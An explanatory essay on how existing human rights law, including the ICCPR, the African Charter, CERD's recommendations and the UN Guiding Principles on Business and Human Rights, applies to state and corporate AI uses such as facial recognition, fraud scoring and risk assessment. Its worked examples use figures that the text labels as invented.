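# Can existing human rights obligations constrain AI deployment without AI-specific legislation?

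## Which rights duties exist, and whom do they bind?

Human rights law sets out what governments owe to people. Its main texts date from the decades after the Second World War and do not mention artificial intelligence. Police forces now use AI to pick faces out of crowds, welfare offices use it to flag suspected fraud, and employers use it to sort job applicants. Each use involves a right that people already hold. Most legislatures have not passed an AI-specific law, so in much of the world a person harmed by an AI system has to rely on older law. How much that law can help her depends first on who owes her a duty.

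### Where the duties come from

A bill of rights is the part of a constitution that lists rights and, in most systems, lets judges set aside government acts that violate them. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that ratify (formally accept) it. The treaty most broadly relevant to AI is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966, which covers privacy, expression, peaceful assembly, fair trial, equality and life. There are also regional treaties, such as the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014), every state had ratified at least one of the nine core UN human rights treaties, and 80 per cent had ratified four or more.

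A treaty body is a committee of independent experts that monitors how states carry out a treaty. The ICCPR's treaty body, the Human Rights Committee, also publishes general comments, which explain how it understands a given article. Like UN resolutions and guidelines, general comments are soft law, which guides interpretation but does not bind by itself. Nobody can sue a state for breaching a general comment, but a judge deciding what counts as an "arbitrary" interference with privacy may well consult one, and the resulting judgment is binding.

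### Respect, protect, fulfil

Lawyers divide a state's human rights duties into three. The duty to respect means that the state must not itself violate rights, so it applies when police scan faces. The duty to protect requires the state to take reasonable steps to stop others from violating rights, such as a recruitment firm whose software gives women lower scores. The duty to fulfil requires the state to take positive action so that people can enjoy their rights in practice. When AI is used in public health care, for example, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) calls on states to keep the service available, affordable, accessible and of good quality.

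The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) is the fullest statement of how these duties work under the ICCPR. The Committee holds that the duties take effect immediately, and that a state cannot excuse a failure by citing political, social, cultural or economic conditions, or its own statutes or constitution. The duties bind every branch of government at every level, so a town council can put its country in breach.

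Under that last rule, a state cannot defend an AI deployment against a claim under the ICCPR by arguing that its law allows the deployment or that it has no law on the subject yet. If existing law and practice leave a Covenant right unprotected, the state has to change them. It need not pass an AI act, because states choose their own means and a general statute that protects the right will satisfy the duty.

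The duty to protect is weaker than the duty to respect in that it is a standard of conduct, so a state does not break it merely because a company did harm. In the Committee's terms, the state must have permitted the harm, or failed to take appropriate measures or exercise due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress it. A claimant therefore has to identify a step the state should have taken but did not, which is usually harder than showing that a police officer acted unlawfully.

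### Why the treaties bind states and not companies

Human rights treaties are agreements between states, so they generally constrain companies only through what states do to implement them. The UN Human Rights Committee therefore holds that the ICCPR duties have no "direct horizontal effect as a matter of international law", meaning that one private party cannot invoke them against another. Some national constitutions do apply rights between private parties, and some other areas of international law, notably the law of armed conflict, bind private parties directly.

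Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), states keep their human rights obligations when they outsource a public service to a private firm, and they should make sure they can oversee the firm's work. For example, a police force that rents face-matching software from a vendor is still responsible for the stops its officers make based on the software's matches.

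The Guiding Principles are the main international text on what companies themselves should do about human rights. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative, developed the 31 principles over six years, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. Under the principles, companies of every size should adopt a public human rights policy, carry out human rights due diligence and help to remedy harm that they cause or contribute to. In due diligence, a company repeatedly assesses its actual and possible effects on people, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action worked and reports on it.

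The face-matching vendor might learn that a client is using the software to identify peaceful protesters. If the vendor contributes to the harm, it should stop contributing and use whatever leverage it has over the client to reduce any remaining harm. If it is linked to the harm only through the sale of its product, it should still use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the contract if that fails. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the vendor should see change.

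The Guiding Principles are not binding. They create no new obligations in international law and treat the corporate responsibility to respect rights as distinct from legal liability. The 2014 United Nations guide nonetheless rejects the word "voluntary", because national statutes and commercial contracts often contain the same demands and companies also face public pressure. That argument holds where such a statute or contract exists. *Digital Technologies and Human Rights* (International Commission of Jurists, 2022) records that France enacted a corporate duty of vigilance in 2017 and Germany a supply-chain due diligence act in 2021. Where neither a statute nor a contract applies, a vendor that ignores the Guiding Principles risks little beyond damage to its reputation.

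### Ordinary law and AI-specific legislation

Human rights duties reach companies mostly through national legislation, and most of that legislation is not about AI. AI-specific legislation is law written to govern AI as such, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the leading example. Data protection law (rules on handling information about identifiable people), equality law and administrative law (rules on how public bodies reach decisions) are not AI-specific, even though they apply to AI systems every day.

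If a clerk with a spreadsheet replaced the AI, the AI Act would no longer apply, but the other laws would. An employer who turns women away would still break equality law, an office that misuses personal files would still break data protection law, and a ministry that decides a claim unfairly would still break administrative law. The comparison table in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same division. It has columns for five data protection statutes, from Europe, India, California, Brazil and China, and a separate column for the AI Act, filled in where that Act adds a duty.

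Some laws are harder to classify as AI-specific. Governments are adding AI clauses to general statutes, a route that analysts at the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy organisation, call a "backdoor" in a study of seven African countries reported in TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws* (2026). A data protection act with an AI clause is still a data protection act, because it regulates personal information. Other laws are about AI but impose no obligations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national readiness, ranks promotion acts below laws that impose obligations and scores ethical principles separately. Only a law with obligations can constrain anyone, so a country with only a promotion act has, for practical purposes, no AI legislation.

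Most countries have no comprehensive AI legislation. *AI legislation*, an early 2026 survey by the consumer-research website Comparitech, found that such legislation binds 33 of 178 countries, 27 of them through the EU Act, and that another 47 are preparing laws. The figure of 33 is generous because it includes El Salvador, whose law has no list of unacceptable practices, and China, which relies on several separate regulations (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the United States has no comprehensive federal statute, and its agencies use powers from existing law. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) found that Nigeria has strategy documents, general laws and sector rules but no standalone act.

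AI-specific laws can also leave gaps in coverage and enforcement. By Comparitech's count, 29 of the 33 countries exempt police uses from some of their prohibitions, and the other four do not restrict those uses. In the jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), only four of 31 AI-specific public bodies have enforcement powers, and one of those four, Kenya's AI commissioner, exists only in a bill before committee.

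### The proportionality test

States can limit most rights without violating them, but no aim can justify restricting certain rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery. For other rights, courts and treaty bodies use the proportionality test. The state must show that a limit has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, is necessary, and does not do more harm than good. A limit that fails any step violates the right.

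The ICCPR's privacy article, Article 17, does not spell out this test. It forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference but, unlike the articles on expression, assembly and association, lists no permitted aims. A government could argue from the text that necessity is not part of the privacy test. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights disagrees, citing the Human Rights Committee's findings on individual complaints from *Toonen v. Australia* in the 1990s onwards. The Committee has been consistent on this point, so a state that relied on the wording alone would be asking it to reverse its position.

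A police camera system shows how the steps work. Cameras at a railway station photograph everyone who passes. Software turns each face into a set of numbers, compares it with the faces on a watchlist and alerts an officer when the similarity passes a threshold. All figures in this example are invented. About 50,000 people pass each day, and the software finds eight in ten of the listed people who walk by. It has a one in ten million chance of wrongly matching a given passer-by with a given name on the list. The police are choosing between two watchlists.

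| Invented figures for ten days | Broad list | Narrow list |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on it | Everyone arrested locally in ten years | People with an arrest warrant for a violent crime |
| Names on the list | 20,000 | 400 |
| Faces scanned | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Listed people who pass | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 8 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 20 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 7% | 29% |

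The first step is to check the legal basis. The law must set out in detail when the police may interfere with privacy. For phone interception, the European Court of Human Rights requires legislation to state which offences justify it, whose communications the authorities may intercept, for how long, how they examine, store and share the material, and when they erase it. The International Commission of Jurists treats that list as a model of what legality requires. Applied to cameras, this standard requires rules on who may go on the watchlist and how long the police keep the images. If the only rule is that officers may add anyone "of interest", the law sets no limit on the watchlist, and the system fails this step however accurate it is.

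Finding people wanted for violent crimes is a legitimate aim. Few measures fail this step, but it sets the aim used in the next two steps. If the police later want to use the cameras for something else, such as recording who attends a demonstration, they need a new justification.

Necessity requires that the measure can achieve its aim and that no less intrusive measure would achieve it equally well. The broad list fails the second requirement, because the narrow list serves the same aim with a fiftieth of the false alerts. The broad list's 80 correct alerts don't change this, since most of those people are not wanted for anything. It is less clear whether the narrow list passes. Suppose that officers with printed photographs would have spotted seven of the ten wanted people, compared with eight using the narrow list. A court would then have to decide whether one extra arrest in ten days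 means that the older method is not equally effective. The High Commissioner adds that a state should first take stock of the surveillance it already has, because the effects accumulate.

The last step is to weigh eight correct alerts against half a million scans and about twenty people whom officers may stop by mistake. The result depends heavily on how long the software keeps the faces that match nobody. If it discards them within a second, most passers-by lose little. If it keeps them for thirty days, the police hold 1.5 million records of who was at the station and when, which could be used for purposes nobody had in mind when the cameras were installed.

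An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the software wrongly matches members of one minority five times as often as everyone else, and they make up a fifth of the crowd. More than half of the false alerts would then be about them, and the deployer would face a discrimination claim as well as a privacy claim.

There is no formula for weighing these facts, so two careful judges could reach different verdicts on the narrow list with immediate deletion, but the broad list with thirty days' storage would be very hard to defend.

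### Five questions for any claim

A claim against an AI system, under whichever constitution or treaty, has to answer the same five questions.

1. Which right? The station cameras touch privacy, equality and, near a protest, freedom of assembly. The choice matters because it decides which limits the state may plead, and whether it may plead any.
2. Which duty-bearer? Against a public body, the claimant can put the proportionality test directly. Against a company she needs an ordinary statute or a constitution that reaches private parties. Otherwise her claim is against the state, for a reasonable step that it failed to take.
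3. Which forum? It may be a national court, a regulator such as a data protection authority, or an international body. Whether a national judge can apply a treaty directly varies from country to country, and the ICCPR does not insist on it.
4. What proof? People often do not know that a system has scanned or scored them, and the watchlist rules, error rates and deletion logs are in the hands of the police and the vendor. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights counts this opacity, some of it technical and some deliberate, as an obstacle to accountability. The state's burden of justification helps, but only once the claimant has shown that there was an interference to justify.
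5. What remedy? The UN Human Rights Committee expects the violation to stop and the victim to receive reparation, which can include compensation and a change in the law. It also accepts that a state may have to order interim measures while a case is pending. For the station cameras, that could mean switching them off before anyone has finished arguing about the error rate.

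## What does the ICCPR require of states where AI is used?

By March 2026 the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bound 175 states, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). None of its articles mentions computers, so its requirements for states that use AI come from general words such as "arbitrary" and "fair", and from how the Human Rights Committee and other UN bodies have interpreted them. The right to life in Article 6 raises separate questions about dangerous AI, while the other articles are relevant to uses that are already common.

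### Privacy and computer files

Article 17 protects information that others can infer about a person as well as information they already have. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' 2021 report on privacy says that privacy covers information that can be derived about a person's life and the decisions based on it. If a welfare office merges its housing, benefits and health insurance records and uses a model to give each household a fraud score, that score is new information about the household. Producing it interferes with the household's privacy even if the office collected every record lawfully.

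The Committee's main statement on such files, General Comment No. 16 (1988), requires states to regulate by law how public and private bodies gather and hold personal information on computers. States must also keep the data from people not authorised by law to have it, and prevent uses incompatible with the Covenant. Everyone should be able to find out, in an intelligible form, what data automatic files hold about them, for what purpose, and who controls the files. They should also be able to ask for correction or deletion of data that is wrong or was collected unlawfully.

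The family could therefore ask for its fraud score and why the office holds it. Correcting the score is harder. In 1988 the Committee had records in mind, and a record of someone's income is either right or wrong. A score of 80 per cent is an estimate, so an honest family can't prove it false by showing that it committed no fraud. The High Commissioner suggests that legislators consider a right to a meaningful explanation and a right to object to fully automated decisions, which implies that existing law does not reliably provide either. An update from the Committee does not look close, since the general comment it was drafting in March 2026 is about freedom of association.

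### Equality and private employers

Article 2 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the Covenant's own rights. Article 26 is broader and requires equal protection in any field that the law regulates. A job or a housing subsidy is not a Covenant right, so a claim about software that allocates either will usually rest on Article 26.

The High Commissioner gives the example of a hiring algorithm that learns from past data favouring white, middle-aged men, and so marks down equally qualified women, people of colour, and younger or older candidates. If a ministry uses it, the state itself is discriminating. If a private firm uses it, the claim depends on General Comment No. 31, in which the Committee extends the state's duties to harm by private persons, for rights that can sensibly apply between private parties. Equality at work is one such right, and the Committee names work and housing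 as fields in which states must protect people from private discrimination. It also notes that Article 17 itself requires legal protection of privacy.

The Committee treats an unjustified discriminatory effect as discrimination even if nobody intended it. A statute that covers only deliberate discrimination would miss most biased software, because a firm may not know that its system marks women down. A state with such a statute needs to close that gap, which it can do by amending its equality act.

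The Committee sometimes specifies how states should protect people from companies. In March 2026 it called on Canada to make human rights due diligence mandatory for businesses (Scoop, *UN Human Rights Committee Publishes Findings On Andorra, Canada, Chad, Moldova*, 2026). Its main concern was mining, but a general due diligence law could also cover companies that sell AI.

### Arrest and trial

Article 9 forbids arbitrary arrest and requires the police to give their reasons when they arrest someone. Police forces use forecasting software to flag individuals as likely offenders. In the High Commissioner's view, an AI assessment alone should not count as reasonable suspicion, because it is only a probability. An officer would need some other fact about the person before making an arrest. The High Commissioner is also sceptical of systems meant to read emotions from faces, since researchers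 have found only a weak link between facial expressions and emotions. Police who use these systems to choose whom to stop, or to judge whether a suspect is lying, put the rights to liberty and a fair trial at risk.

Article 14 governs the trial. Some courts decide on bail or a sentence using a risk score, which software calculates from the defendant's criminal record, work and schooling, and sometimes from information about family and friends. The method usually remains secret. Article 14 entitles a defendant to adequate means to prepare a defence, but she can't argue that her brother's convictions pushed up her score if nobody will tell her whether the software counted them. The High Commissioner asks states to ensure that intellectual property rights do not block scrutiny, and to avoid systems that seriously affect rights if nobody can audit them. The text of Article 14 contains neither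 requirement, so a defendant has to persuade the judge that a secret score makes the trial unfair.

### Speech and elections

Article 19 becomes relevant when a law threatens platforms with fines for illegal posts. The cheapest way to comply is an automatic filter, and filters also delete lawful posts. The state has to justify these deletions because its law created the pressure to filter. Under Article 19 it may restrict expression only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals. The High Commissioner warned in 2021 that filtering duties could spread the use of AI without regard to its severe effect on expression. In 2024 the Committee asked the United Kingdom to make sure that its Online Safety Act does not undermine free expression, according to Human Rights Tracker's *ICCPR concluding observations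 2024, paragraph 51*. When a platform decides by itself what to promote or demote, there is no state measure to challenge, and a claimant can rely only on the state's weaker duty to protect.

Article 25 guarantees the right to vote without "unreasonable restrictions". If an electoral commission used matching software to remove duplicate names from a register of ten million, and wrongly deleted one name in a thousand, it would turn away 10,000 eligible voters. In General Comment No. 25 (1996) the Committee tells states to make registration easy and not to obstruct it, so the commission would at least need to warn people before deleting their names and quickly restore any deleted by mistake. The Committee also says voters should be able to form their opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". This could cover faked recordings of candidates, although a state that bans them must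 also satisfy Article 19. The High Commissioner did not address voting in 2021, and UN guidance on AI is less detailed on voting than on policing.

### Facial recognition at protests

Article 21 protects peaceful assembly, and the Committee has applied it to facial recognition. In General Comment No. 37 (2020), it says people keep their right to privacy when they gather in public. Facial recognition that identifies individuals in a crowd can infringe that right, and so can monitoring social media to find out who attended. Surveillance must never aim to intimidate participants. It needs a published legal framework that courts can review, and independent scrutiny of decisions to collect, share or keep people's data. The Committee also says participants may generally stay anonymous, for example by wearing masks, unless their conduct gives grounds for arrest.

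A state that met these conditions could go on using facial recognition. In May 2024, the Committee was stricter with the United Kingdom, asking it to stop its police from using facial recognition, or any other tool of mass surveillance, at protests (Human Rights Tracker, *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 53*). The Committee issues concluding observations after it examines a state's periodic report, and like general comments, they are not binding. The paragraph cites General Comment No. 37 only as the standard for reviewing protest legislation such as the Public Order Act 2023. The Committee didn't explain why conditions that might be enough elsewhere were not enough in Britain.

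The recommendation is also limited to protests. Privacy International's *UN Human Rights Committee urges United Kingdom to respect the right* recounts that the campaign group had asked for a ban on all live facial recognition. Cameras on an ordinary shopping street remain subject to the general test under Article 17, and the paragraph does not specify what the police should do when a march passes them.

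### France, and the findings since

Six months later the Committee considered AI video surveillance in France, which had authorised it for high-risk events as an experiment until March 2025 and used it at the Paris Olympics. The software searched camera footage for things such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, and the law did not allow it to recognise faces. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Concluding observations on the sixth periodic report of France* (2024) questioned whether the measures were proportionate. It noted a finding by France's human rights commission that the data protection authority lacked the resources to oversee video surveillance in public spaces. It recommended a thorough assessment of the experiment and asked France to ensure that nobody uses the technology without people's "knowledge or consent". This response was milder, which makes sense because the software does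 not identify anyone.

Neither France nor the United Kingdom has to respond soon to the Committee's AI recommendations. The Committee picks a few recommendations from each review for an early reply, and it did not pick the AI recommendations for either state. France must report by November 2027 on police force, freedom of expression and the policing of assemblies. The British list, according to Human Rights Tracker's *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 59*, covers past violations, counter-terrorism and the treatment of migrants. France will receive its next set of questions in 2030 and be reviewed again in Geneva in 2032, by which time any system the Committee assessed in 2024 will be out of date.

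The Committee has also had less time for such questions. The UN's funding crisis forced it to cancel its autumn 2025 session and cut its meetings over the reporting period from three to two. UN Geneva's *In Dialogue with Canada, Experts of the Human Rights Committee* (2026) records that in March 2026 members pressed Canada on a border bill that would widen surveillance powers and a cybersecurity bill that could force companies to break encryption. The published highlights of that session's findings on Andorra, Canada, Chad, Moldova and Slovakia mention neither AI nor facial recognition, though highlights omit most recommendations.

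Article 4 lets a state suspend some rights, including privacy and assembly, during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, provided it notifies other states. In its review of France, the Committee also found that some pandemic restrictions were severe enough to require a notice that France never sent. During the same pandemic, governments used AI to flag people as possibly infectious and order them to isolate. A government that does so again must keep the measures temporary, strictly necessary and open to review by a judge, even in an emergency.

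### From a moratorium to red lines

In 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked states to suspend the use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces. These systems identify people at a distance by their faces or by other features such as voice or gait. The suspension would last at least until the responsible authorities could show that they complied with privacy and data protection standards and that the systems had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. She also asked states to ban AI applications that cannot be used in compliance with human rights law, and gave social scoring by governments as an example.

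Bachelet's proposed moratorium would require the police to justify scanning people before they do it, whereas in ordinary litigation someone has to discover that a camera scanned her and then bring a claim. The difference would matter most in countries where few people can afford to sue. But the High Commissioner can only recommend that states impose a moratorium.

Other UN experts have since called for stricter limits. In June 2025 Lyra Jakulevičienė, who chaired the UN working group on business and human rights, called for "clear red lines" on systems that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights. Her examples, quoted in Biometric Update's *UN cautions govts to safeguard human rights in AI procurement*, were remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing. These prohibitions would have no end date, even if the systems became more accurate.

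In June 2026 the High Commissioner's office submitted a report to the Human Rights Council focused on due diligence. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the report covers the duties of states from the design of an AI system to its operation. The same month, the UN's Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism, an independent expert who reports to the Council, issued a paper on facial recognition in policing and national security, according to a notice from the Nexa Center (2026).

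### The racial discrimination convention

The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD), which monitors another treaty, has gone into more practical detail. That treaty, the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, binds 182 states. It does not mention algorithms, or even racial profiling, but it forbids public authorities to discriminate and requires effective remedies. CERD derived a ban on racial profiling from those duties, and in November 2020 it applied the ban to software in General Recommendation No. 36. According to Moeckli (2022), in *General Recommendation No. 36 (2020) on Preventing and Combating Racial Profiling*, this was the first document in which an international human rights body dealt thoroughly with algorithmic profiling by police.

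CERD explains how a system can discriminate without any data on race. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity where neighbourhoods are segregated, as can arrest records where police have long concentrated on one area. Police who follow a model trained on those records send more officers there, and the additional arrests appear to confirm the prediction.

Under the recommendations, a state should define a system's purpose and regulate its use before its police buy it. It should assess the human rights impact of facial recognition before adopting it, and consider a pilot under an independent body before using it nationwide. Once the system is running, the state should disclose that it exists, explain what data it uses, let researchers examine the code and keep monitoring its effects. If an assessment shows a high risk of discrimination, the state should take measures to avoid using the technology,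 and companies should not sell a system whose risks they cannot reduce.

Moeckli, a professor of public international law, thinks CERD's definition of profiling is too broad. It covers any reliance on race, colour or origin, even for objective reasons, so it would include police searching for a man of a particular skin colour because a witness described him. This criticism matters less for AI, since most of the tools that worry CERD predict who might offend rather than look for a known suspect. General Recommendation No. 36 does not bind states either, though Moeckli notes that courts occasionally cite CERD's recommendations.

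### Can an agency work with the word "arbitrary"?

Those who think the Covenant's general wording is enough can point to how the Committee has used it. The Committee questioned the Olympic cameras without a new treaty, and in *Madhewoo v. Mauritius* it applied Article 17 to a biometric identity card. General wording also still applies as technology changes. Article 17 covers both facial recognition and software that recognises people by the way they walk, which a statute on facial recognition would not cover.

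People who have to run these systems may be less impressed. Under General Comment No. 37, a police chief could scan faces along the route of a march if she had a published legal framework and independent oversight. Under the 2024 British findings, she would keep the cameras off. Under Bachelet's moratorium, she would wait until she could show that the software had no "significant accuracy issues", with no figure for "significant". CERD would have her consider a pilot. The French findings would leave her unsure whether a sign at the station exit is enough for "knowledge or consent". She would still not know what similarity score should trigger an alert, or how many days she may keep the images.

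Some rules in UN guidance are clear enough to apply without a lawyer. The High Commissioner says that an AI assessment alone is not grounds for suspicion, and that it is disproportionate to demand biometric identification from welfare claimants without offering an alternative. Blanket retention of everyone's communications data is also disproportionate. But these rules settle only extreme cases, and most decisions fall between those extremes.

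The objection is correct that the Covenant does not supply operating rules. The stronger reply to it is that Article 17 forbids interference that is "unlawful" as well as interference that is "arbitrary". As with the station cameras, scanning is lawful only under a law that says in detail when it may happen. If the police chief can find no rule on watchlists or deletion, she is not free to choose her own, because without such a rule the scanning is unlawful under the Covenant.

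A police act, or a binding code made under it, could supply those rules without AI-specific legislation. But the rules have to be specific enough to govern face matching, so a general power to prevent crime, which is all some police forces have, would not be enough.

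## What does the African Charter require, and what has the African Commission said about AI?

Two general human rights treaties, the ICCPR and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, bind nearly every African state. The Organisation of African Unity, now the African Union (AU), adopted the Charter in 1981, and every AU member except Morocco has ratified it. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) monitors the Charter much as the Human Rights Committee monitors the ICCPR. There is also an African Court, whose judgments are binding.

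### How the Charter differs from the ICCPR

The Charter lists the rights to work, health and education alongside the rights to life and a fair trial, so a claimant would argue many AI cases differently under it than under the ICCPR. For example, a patient harmed by a hospital's diagnostic software can rely directly on Article 16 of the Charter, the right to the best attainable state of health, whereas under the ICCPR she would have to present her complaint as one about life or equality.

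The Charter has no clause that lets a state suspend rights in an emergency. The Commission held in the 1990s that even a civil war does not excuse violations, so a government that used AI to trace infected people during an epidemic would have to justify the tracing under the same rules that apply at any other time.

Articles 19 to 24 give rights to whole peoples. They cover equality and freedom from domination, self-determination, control of wealth and natural resources, development, peace and security, and a satisfactory environment. The Charter does not define a "people", but in 2009 the Commission accepted that a community within a state can be one. The case concerned the Endorois, pastoralists whom Kenya had evicted from land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. The Commission found that Kenya should have consulted the Endorois and shared the benefits with them, and that it needed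 their free, prior and informed consent for any project with a major impact on their territory.

Suppose a state broadcaster licenses forty years of radio recordings in a minority language to a foreign company to train speech software. Individual speakers may have no strong claim because the programmes were public, but the community might have one because nobody consulted it or offered it a share of the benefits. No tribunal has ruled on such a claim. Article 21, on wealth and natural resources, fits awkwardly because its remedy is for "spoliation", and copying a recording does not take it away from anyone. Article 22, on development, fits better because it concerns who benefits.

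Articles 27 to 29 impose duties on individuals, such as respecting other people without discrimination and not compromising the security of the state. In an AI case, a claimant might argue that a company, as a legal person, owes the duty not to discriminate. A government might argue that citizens' duty not to compromise state security requires them to accept facial recognition.

The Commission dealt with the second argument in *Media Rights Agenda v Nigeria* (1998). It held that the only legitimate grounds for limiting Charter rights are those in Article 27(2): the rights of others, collective security, morality and common interest. It added that a limit must be strictly proportionate to the advantage it brings and absolutely necessary for it. Article 27, which concerns duties, is therefore also the source of the Charter's proportionality test, which a government must meet when it cites security.

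### Privacy without a privacy article

The African Charter has no article on privacy, the right on which most surveillance cases rest. A separate African treaty on children's rights does protect children's privacy.

The African Charter has no express right to privacy, but the Commission can draw on other sources when it interprets the Charter. Article 60 requires it to "draw inspiration from" international human rights law, including UN instruments, and Article 61 lets it consider other treaties, African practices and general principles of law as subsidiary sources. It can therefore use Article 17 of the ICCPR, which protects privacy, to interpret the Charter's rights to dignity, integrity of the person and information. It went further in *SERAC v Nigeria*, an oil pollution case, where it derived rights to housing and food from articles that mention neither.

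The other way is Article 45, which lets the Commission lay down principles on which governments "may base their legislations". In 2019 it used this power to adopt the Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa. Principle 40 gives everyone a right to privacy, including the protection of personal information. Under Principle 41, states may not collect or analyse people's communications indiscriminately. They may carry out targeted surveillance under a law, for a specific and legitimate reason, if an independent judicial authority approves it first, and they must later notify the person concerned. Under Principle 42, states should adopt data protection laws that let people see, correct and object to the use of their information. Principle 39 mentions AI explicitly: states should ensure that internet intermediaries, such as social media platforms, use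 it in ways compatible with human rights.

Principle 41 is written for communications, so it applies more clearly to software that reads messages than to cameras that scan faces. Someone challenging face-scanning cameras would do better to rely on Principles 40 and 42, since a face template is personal information.

The Charter has no privacy clause, and a government could argue that a declaration about expression cannot add one. The Declaration is also soft law, and its use of "may" leaves governments free to legislate otherwise. But almost every party to the Charter has also ratified the ICCPR, so when the Commission uses Article 17 of the ICCPR to interpret the Charter, it holds these states to a duty they have already accepted. The Commission's argument is weaker against the few states that have not ratified the ICCPR.

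### What two pollution cases imply for imported AI

The main African rulings on a state's duty to control companies are about pollution. In *SERAC v Nigeria*, decided in October 2001, two campaign groups complained about oil production in Ogoniland in the Niger Delta. A consortium of the state oil company and Shell had contaminated the soil and water there, and soldiers had attacked villages that protested. The Commission found that Nigeria had violated the rights to life, health, property and a satisfactory environment, among others. It held that governments must use legislation and effective enforcement to protect people from harm by private parties, and that Nigeria had instead given the oil companies a "green light".

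The Commission also listed what the rights to health and a satisfactory environment require. A state must at least permit independent scientific monitoring. Before any major industrial development, it must require and publish environmental and social impact studies. It must inform the communities at risk and give them a meaningful chance to be heard.

The African Court considered the duty to protect in *LIDHO v Côte d'Ivoire*, decided in September 2023. In August 2006 the *Probo Koala*, a ship chartered by the commodity trader Trafigura, unloaded more than 500 cubic metres of toxic waste in Abidjan. A local contractor with no means of treating the waste dumped it at sites around the city. The authorities counted 17 deaths, and more than 100,000 people sought medical care. In 2007 the government accepted 95 billion CFA francs from Trafigura and gave up its legal claims against the company.

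The Court found violations of the rights to life, health, a satisfactory environment, information and an effective remedy. Trafigura's part in the disaster did not excuse the state, which had failed to prevent the dumping or secure justice for the victims. The Court ordered Côte d'Ivoire to set up a compensation fund, open an independent investigation and reform its law so that companies can be held liable.

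Neither case is about software, but the reasoning also applies to an imported AI system. Suppose a health ministry buys a foreign product that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in clinics without a radiologist. The figures in this example are invented. The software screens 100,000 people a year, of whom 2,000 have the disease. In the vendor's trials, on patients in other countries, it found 90 per cent of cases, so the ministry expects it to miss 200 people a year. In the ministry's own clinics, where the X-ray machines are older and many patients also have HIV, it finds 75 per cent and misses 500, so the clinics send home 300 more sick people a year than the ministry expected.

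On the reasoning in *SERAC*, the ministry should have let independent researchers test the software on local patients, published an impact study before the launch, and told patients what the software does. On the reasoning in *LIDHO*, once the misses became known, the ministry would have to investigate them and tell the public, and it could not settle with the vendor on terms that left the patients without a remedy.

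A state would have two good answers. The first is that it may be less involved than Nigeria, which owned a majority share of the oil venture, or Côte d'Ivoire, whose officials let the waste into the port. The ministry that buys the X-ray software is involved in a similar way, but a foreign lender whose scoring app reaches customers through an app store never deals with an official. As under the ICCPR, the claimant would have to name the step that the state failed to take.

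The second answer is that the standard a state must meet is less clear for AI. Côte d'Ivoire was a party to the Bamako Convention, which bans the import of hazardous waste into Africa, so there was little doubt about what it should have prevented. No treaty specifies which medical software an African health ministry must refuse. A ministry that asked the vendor for test results and received good ones could argue that it had taken reasonable steps. The Commission's texts on AI could help settle what counts as reasonable.

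### The Commission's texts, 2015 to 2026

The first of these texts, General Comment No. 3 on the right to life (November 2015), addresses weapons. In it, the Commission wrote that armed forces should consider new weapons technologies only if they strengthen the protection of life. Paragraph 35 adds that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". An earlier paragraph similarly requires police officers to remain personally in control of the release of force. The general comment is addressed to states and is not binding, but its rule on human control is the most specific the Commission has adopted on AI, because an officer can tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.

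In February 2021 the Commission addressed AI in general in Resolution 473, the ACHPR's *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021). It asked states to work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework for AI and to make sure that imported systems suit African conditions. It also asked the AU to develop a regulatory framework for the continent, asked AI companies to respect human rights, and committed itself to a study. Although the resolution only makes requests of others, the one about imported systems is useful in the tuberculosis example, because a state that had never checked whether its software worked on local patients would find it hard to claim that it had followed the Commission's guidance.

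Two resolutions followed in March 2025, both listed in the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 82nd Ordinary Session* (2025). Resolution 630 is about how states can monitor technology companies' efforts against false information, including through independent fact-checking. The Commission also referred in that resolution to a recent "regress" by technology companies. Meta had announced two months earlier that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Resolution 631 is about public interest content on platforms.

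A summary by the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria shows that the two resolutions assign most of the work to the Commission's own Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression, who is to draft guidelines on both subjects. The only request to companies is to carry out transparent human rights impact assessments before changing their services and ahead of risky situations such as elections, health crises and possible violent conflict. States receive no instructions until the guidelines exist. The resolutions are also about platforms, so they affect AI mainly where it ranks, removes or generates posts, and they don't cover uses such as a welfare office's fraud model.

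Work on the guidelines for Resolution 630 has been slow. Campaigners and UNESCO began consultations in 2025 (CIPESA, *Consultations Launched for African Guidelines on Ensuring Information Integrity on Tech Platforms*, 2025), and in February 2026 Moxii Africa (2026) was still bringing regulators together to discuss what the guidelines should contain.

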